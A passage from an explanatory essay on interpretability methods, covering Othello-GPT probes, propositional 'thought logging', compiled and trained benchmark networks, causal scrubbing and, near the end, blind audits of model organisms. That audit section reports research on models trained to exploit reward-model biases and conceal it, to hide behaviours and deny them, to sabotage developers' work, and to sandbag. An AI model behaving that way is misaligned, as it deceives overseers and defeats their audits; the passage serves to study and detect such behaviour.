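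To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation by checking a few conditions, such as whether a certain square is empty. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the neurons in this layer and the next detect patterns that make a particular move legal.

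Singh and colleagues then ablated the neurons linked to one such pattern. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The difference was clearer away from the centre, where the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the others. The neurons therefore do some of what their rules describe, but most of the ablations left the move with much of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that track changes of ownership without using such rules.

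These findings are compatible with the claim that the network has a model of its world, at least under the definition in *MetaOthello* (2026), which counts any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. A patchwork of rules that no person would use can still produce such a representation.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba found in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) that the total probability the Othello network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. They also cite a study of a version trained on championship games, which predicted a move after one opening but not after a different opening that led to the same board. So even if a probe could read the network's internal board perfectly, that board wouldn't fully explain its moves.

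### From board states to beliefs

David Chalmers wants to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring a proposition like "there is a black disc on E4". He calls this propositional interpretability. He argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could belong to "kill humans" or to "don't kill humans". The proposition alone isn't enough either, because a system that expects a war is very different from one that wants a war.

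The long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, which means automatically recording a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, a log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of achieving it, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes infinitely many trivial consequences of it. He suggests recording only the currently active attitudes or the most important ones. He calls the paper a rough draft, and it contains notes about parts still to be written, so his views may change.

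Deciding what an internal state represents requires a theory of content. David Chalmers notes that most such theories rely on one or both of two principles:

- **Information:** A state represents something if it correlates with it under the relevant conditions, such as those during training. If a neuron is usually active when there is a cat in the picture, it may represent cats.
- **Use:** A state represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. If boosting the neuron makes the system look for cats, that also suggests that it represents cats.

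Probes look for information in a state, and interventions test whether the network uses that state. A state can satisfy one principle without the other. In the earlier network with a dormant pathway, one neuron always equalled the input, but the rest of the network didn't use it. The reverse can happen when researchers edit a language model's "belief" about the Eiffel Tower. The edited model puts the tower in Rome and advises people who want to see it to fly there, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". David Chalmers takes this as a sign that such edits don't reach a robust representation of the proposition.

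Othello-GPT satisfies both principles, which makes it one of the best cases for ascribing something like a belief. It is less clear which belief to ascribe. David Chalmers describes the network as representing that there is a black disc on E4, but the relabelling suggests that the network represents whose disc it is. The entry for E4 in a log would stay the same until someone captured the disc if the log used colours, but would change after every ordinary move if it used "mine" and "yours".

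He also lists several reasons why probes can't yet produce a thought log. Each probe tests for a proposition that a researcher has chosen in advance, and training it requires knowing when that proposition is true. That is easy to know for a board game but hard for most of what people discuss with a chatbot. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves without labelled examples, by measuring how much the activations changed from one move to the next. Their measure ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

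Probes find states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to use probes to find goals. Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of propositions, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. A model's written reasoning is in sentences, but it often misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

### Two sets of beliefs and goals for the same moves

Philosophers faced a similar problem with people. Quine imagined translating an unknown language from scratch, and Donald Davidson extended the idea to radical interpretation. The interpreter has only a person's behaviour, and looks for the beliefs, desires and meanings that make the best sense of it. But beliefs and desires explain actions only together, so an interpreter can often change one and still explain the same behaviour by changing the other. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect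 sun and want shade.

The same can happen with Othello-GPT. At the start of a game, Black has discs on D4 and E5, White has discs on D5 and E4, and it is Black's turn. Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that the probe reports D5 as "mine" instead of "yours". These two interpretations make the same predictions before and after the edit:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Reversed interpretation |
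|---|---|---|
| Belief about D4 and E5 | They are mine | They are yours |
| Belief about D5 and E4 | They are yours | They are mine |
| Goal | Move where I legally can | Move where you legally could |
| Predicted moves | C5, D6, E3, F4 | C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| What the edit does to the belief about D5 | Changes it to "mine" | Changes it to "yours" |
| Predicted moves after the edit | E3, F3, F4 | E3, F3, F4 |

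The rules treat both players alike, so the two interpretations also give the same predictions for every other position and every other edit of this kind. All the successful edits in the experiments are therefore equally likely under both interpretations (a likelihood ratio of 1). They are good evidence that the network uses the state the probe reads, but not that this state means "mine" rather than "yours".

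The 2026 conference paper *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises this problem for thought logging. It argues that if a system's attitudes are whatever best rationalises its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well. There would then be no single correct log, and a log's contents would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. This matters for safety because whether we can trust a system seems to depend on which beliefs and desires it has. The paper concludes that people must either give up this view of attitudes or justify constraints strict enough to pick out one set.

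The objection comes mainly from critics like this one. David Chalmers remarks that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies", but doesn't include the problem in his list of objections. His draft contains three ideas that could serve as replies, although he introduces them for other purposes.

### Internal facts

The philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter much more evidence than Davidson did. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a person called Karl, and asked how to work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. David Chalmers proposes a version for AI systems that starts from the computational facts, including the weights and activations, and any relevant facts about the environment. Lewis's task was hypothetical because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about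 a network.

Together with the information principle, these facts rule out the reversed interpretation. The state that the probe labels "mine" occurs almost only when the disc belongs to the player about to move, so on the reversed interpretation the network would be wrong about nearly every disc in every game. Interpreters do choose the information principle, and a critic can object to that, but it is a general rule that they can adopt before they look at this network, so they haven't chosen it to get a particular answer here.

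It is harder to rule out the rival explanation that the network has beliefs only about lists of moves, not about a board. Since the list determines the board, a state that correlates with "D5 is mine" correlates equally well with "this list is one of those after which D5 would be mine". The correlation therefore can't show which of the two the network believes. The edits to unreachable boards provide better evidence, because no list of legal moves leads to such a board. If the beliefs were about lists, the edited network would have beliefs that no list could satisfy, and it is unclear what it should then predict. Its predictions matched the legal moves on the impossible board almost perfectly, which is good, though not conclusive, evidence that the states are about the board.

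Goals are harder to identify from internal states than beliefs are. Li and colleagues measured how much the prediction of a move depended on each square. In the network trained on random games, it depended almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. This difference would be expected if the first network aimed to play legally and the second aimed to play well, but also if both aimed only to predict what the players in their training games would do next. Knowing every activation doesn't remove this ambiguity without a theory of what makes an internal state a goal, and David Chalmers accepts that nobody has a complete one.

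### Attitudes without minds

Some people object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. David Chalmers responds by defining generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

This avoids a difficult debate about minds, but indeterminacy affects thermostats too. Someone could say that the thermostat represents the temperature as 50 and aims for 60, with every other reading also 10 degrees too low. Under either this interpretation or the ordinary one, it would turn the heating on and off at the same times. The information principle again favours the ordinary interpretation, because the state said to represent 50 degrees occurs when the room is at 60.

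The reply is more helpful if researchers build that principle into their definition of a generalised attitude, for example by counting a state as a belief only if it passes both a probe test and an intervention test. A log would then have clear rules, and two teams that followed them should produce similar entries. This is close to the second option in the conference paper, which is to set stricter constraints. Researchers would still have to show that attitudes defined this way predict what the system does in new situations.

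### More than one explanation

David Chalmers also calls himself an explanatory pluralist. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than one in terms of beliefs and goals. But the latter may be easier to understand, give reasons for what the system did, and capture patterns that a list of computations would miss. In his earlier work on rocks and automata, he similarly accepted that one physical system can implement several computations at once.

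Pluralism works well for the two ways of labelling the board. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white", so researchers can use whichever is more convenient. Pluralism also lets people describe the same network as both tracking the board and applying hundreds of local rules.

It is less satisfactory for the ordinary and reversed interpretations. They predict the same moves, but under one the network is nearly always right about the board, and under the other it is nearly always wrong. Someone reading a thought log to find out whether an AI system has misunderstood its situation can't accept both.

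## Models whose mechanism is known in advance

Most of the networks discussed so far learned their own way of doing a task, so researchers had no known mechanism to check their explanations against. To get one, they can build a network whose mechanism they know, then see what an interpretability method or a team of investigators finds in it. A null network, by contrast, lacks the mechanism. With both kinds of network, researchers can measure how often an explanation matches the network's behaviour when it is true and when it is false.

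### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs have two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position in the text separately and becomes an MLP layer. The other averages a value over selected positions and becomes an attention head. The compiler arranges these parts in layers so that each step comes after the steps it depends on, and it gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations.

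One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

1. Set "is x" to 1 wherever the token is x, and to 0 elsewhere.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average "is x" over the selected positions.

The compiled network has four layers. The first attention layer does nothing, and is there only because the design has to start with one. The first MLP layer carries out step 1, the second attention layer carries out steps 2 and 3, and the last MLP layer does nothing. For the input "x a c x", the network computes:

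| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| "Is x", from the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected by the second attention layer | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The right circuit therefore contains the first MLP layer and the second attention layer, and a method that includes either of the other two layers is wrong. Researchers can also use the program to predict the result of every swap. For example, copying "is x" at position 2 from a run on "x x c x" should raise the last output from 1/2 to 3/4.

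Lindner and colleagues compare ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar object. Compiled networks, much like Hacking's grid, give researchers a known structure on which to test a method. But these networks are unusually tidy, with most of their weights at zero, so Lindner and colleagues consider success on them a minimum standard for a method.

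They also trained the networks to use fewer dimensions, to make them more realistic. The network in the example could go from 14 dimensions to 6 without doing worse. A network that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, even though the training penalised such differences. The original network had a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a single quantity. Someone who checked only its accuracy would not have noticed that the known mechanism no longer described the network correctly.

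### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to follow circuits chosen in advance. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

They started from a method by Geiger and colleagues, which assigns each step of an algorithm to a part of the network and trains the network until swaps in those parts have the predicted effects. This method never alters the parts that have no assigned step. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that computes 3x + 2 and has three units, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the output is the sum of these units:

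A = 3x, B = x, C = 2 − x

According to the explanation, the output depends on x only through A. Suppose a researcher tests this with x = 5 as the source and x = 1 as the base. Swapping in the source's value of A gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which is the right answer for x = 5, as the explanation predicts. The same happens for every other pair, so the IIA is 100%. But swapping B instead gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, whereas under the explanation the output should have stayed at 5, the answer for x = 1. B does affect the output, but C normally cancels its effect.

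Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained with the original method reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% across the 16 main tasks, but parts outside the intended circuit often changed the output. These networks matched perfectly under intervention despite having the wrong circuit. The stricter training method used for InterpBench also penalises a network whenever swapping an outside part changes its output, and those parts then had little effect. Since both kinds of network score 100%, a perfect IIA doesn't help tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is 1).

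The stricter method still leaves some doubt about the answer key, because a part outside the circuit can contribute a constant. If B were always 0 and C always 2, the network would pass every swap, but setting C to zero (zero ablation) would turn 3x + 2 into 3x. Gupta and colleagues found that outside parts mattered under zero ablation, though not when they replaced the parts' outputs with averages. They accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

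### Scores against a known circuit

Testing on networks whose mechanism is known can settle comparisons that were previously inconclusive. Earlier work compared two methods for finding circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing, on a few tasks, including some whose circuits people had found by hand, and saw no significant difference. On the 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC result would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. A faster method based on integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

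*MIB* includes a network of this kind, but most of the benchmark has no answer key:

| Part of the benchmark | What the score measures | Known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding circuits in a purpose-built network | Whether true connections rank above others | Yes |
| Finding circuits in four language models | Faithfulness at many circuit sizes | No |
| Finding variables in language models | Mostly IIA for a proposed algorithm | No |

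The score for the purpose-built network is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. For the language models, the table below uses the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Both columns are for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
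|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patch each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Approximate patching, using averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Approximate patching, using other prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random choice on the known circuit. Across the ten methods in the benchmark, the rankings on these two tests have a correlation of about zero, or roughly 0.35 when exact patching is excluded.

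The columns describe different networks, so these results don't prove that exact patching found the wrong circuit in GPT-2. Exact patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which can miss the effect of removing several at once. The faithfulness test also favours methods that take their replacement activations from other prompts, because the test does the same. Still, the results give little reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is the best at finding true ones.

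One part of the benchmark tests whether methods can isolate a variable, such as the continent a city is in. In Gemma 2 2B, distributed alignment search had an average IIA of 75% across layers for this variable. Choosing the best neurons gave 66%, choosing the best SAE features gave 64%, and swapping all the activations gave 48%. SAE features were generally no better than neurons on the other tasks either.

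Nobody knows whether Gemma stores the continent as a separate variable. This uncertainty matters more when scores are low. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, no method averaged more than 54% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance. Like low scores from linear maps, these results don't show whether the variable is absent or stored in another form. Tests where the correct answer is known in advance, such as the one Korznikov and colleagues ran on artificial data, avoid this ambiguity.

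### Causal scrubbing

If an explanation implies that some difference between inputs doesn't matter, swapping activations between inputs that differ in that way shouldn't change the network's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests this by working out which activations should be interchangeable under the explanation, replacing them with activations from other inputs, and checking whether the behaviour changes. The test is stricter than ablating everything outside a circuit because it can also replace activations inside the circuit.

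In the compiled program, for example, "a", "b" and "c" are interchangeable because none of them is x. Replacing activations from "x a c x" with those from "x b b x" therefore leaves the last output at 1/2. If the last output depended only on the last token, the earlier activations could also come from "a c b x". But that replacement changes the output to 1/4, so this explanation fails.

Redwood Research used the method to refine an explanation of how a small language model continues repeated text, and to study a network that checks whether parentheses balance. According to Lindner and colleagues, the language model study showed that a well-known explanation needed changes even for small models without MLP layers.

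False explanations can still pass if their errors cancel. Suppose a network's preference for the right answer is the sum of two parts. Part A always contributes 3. Part D adds 1 for questions and subtracts 1 for statements, which are equally common. Someone claims that D is irrelevant, so the test replaces its activation with one from a random input:

| Input | D taken from | Original preference | Preference after scrubbing |
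|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Question | 4 | 4 |
| Question | Statement | 4 | 2 |
| Statement | Question | 2 | 4 |
| Statement | Statement | 2 | 2 |

The average preference is 3 both before and after. The network's preference is still 4 half the time and 2 half the time, so its average loss doesn't change either, and the false explanation gets a perfect score. Comparing the preferences input by input would show that the explanation is false, because half of them change by 2.

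Errors can also cancel within a single input. In the network for 3x + 2, B and C always add up to 2 if both come from the same replacement input, so scrubbing them together changes nothing, but they no longer cancel if they come from different inputs. A researcher therefore has to decide which activations to replace together, and report the result for individual inputs as well as the average. She should also report how much she replaced, because an explanation in which every difference is important leaves nothing to scrub and passes automatically.

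### Blind audits of language models

Researchers can also train an objective or a habit into a language model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. These audits test a broader skill than finding circuits, because the investigators have to come up with the right explanation themselves. In 2025, four human teams investigated a model whose developers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy for other researchers to study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

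Interpretability tools can suggest what to look for. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator used such a tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then set out to test that hypothesis.

One model can't show how often this works. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They trained half of the models on conversations that show the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to admit to it, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

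| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the best behavioural tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool meant to make the model more honest by altering its activations | 22.3% |

The best behavioural tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For those models, five tools that use a model's internals averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, both rates were about 34%. SAEs added little for any kind of model.

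The internals may still have contained useful evidence despite these results. Some tools did well when researchers tested them separately but didn't help the investigator. It sometimes used them too little, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might gain more from the same tools. The success rates may also overstate what the investigator learned, because it can list the right behaviour among ten guesses without knowing which guess is right.

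Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms on harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent that tested the models' behaviour, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. It had also flagged individual examples from the other two, but the auditor noticed these among about 2,100 transcripts only after reading the ones with the most worrying scores.

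This test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder blind test, which the auditors lost. Probes did better than behavioural tests but raised false alarms about harmless models.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

A method's success on a planted mechanism may not carry over to mechanisms that networks learn on their own. The AuditBench results support this concern. The best behavioural tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but it helped much less with models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that simple interpretability tools can reveal the data used in some document-based training. A tool might therefore succeed by detecting traces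 of how researchers planted a behaviour, which wouldn't help with a behaviour that arose in another way.

Planting can also make a method look worse than it is. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. They argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This argument is reasonable for many methods, but less so for one that fails because of a side effect of the planting. Lindner and colleagues similarly warn that a method might rely on properties of ordinary networks that compiled ones lack.

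Some evidence also suggests that planted mechanisms can be realistic. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights of their InterpBench network have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network, while the weights of the Tracr version are distributed very differently. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network and removed the parts it rejected. The effect on accuracy in the ordinary networks was closer to the effect in the InterpBench networks than to the effect in the Tracr ones. But these networks are very small and each perform only one task, so the comparison can't show whether planted circuits resemble those in a large language model, where many mechanisms share the same parts.

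In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, the built circuits passed the strict tests and the indirect-object circuit failed them. This may be because learned mechanisms are less cleanly separated from the rest of the network, or because the proposed indirect-object circuit is wrong in places. We can't determine which from these tests, because GPT-2's true mechanism isn't known.
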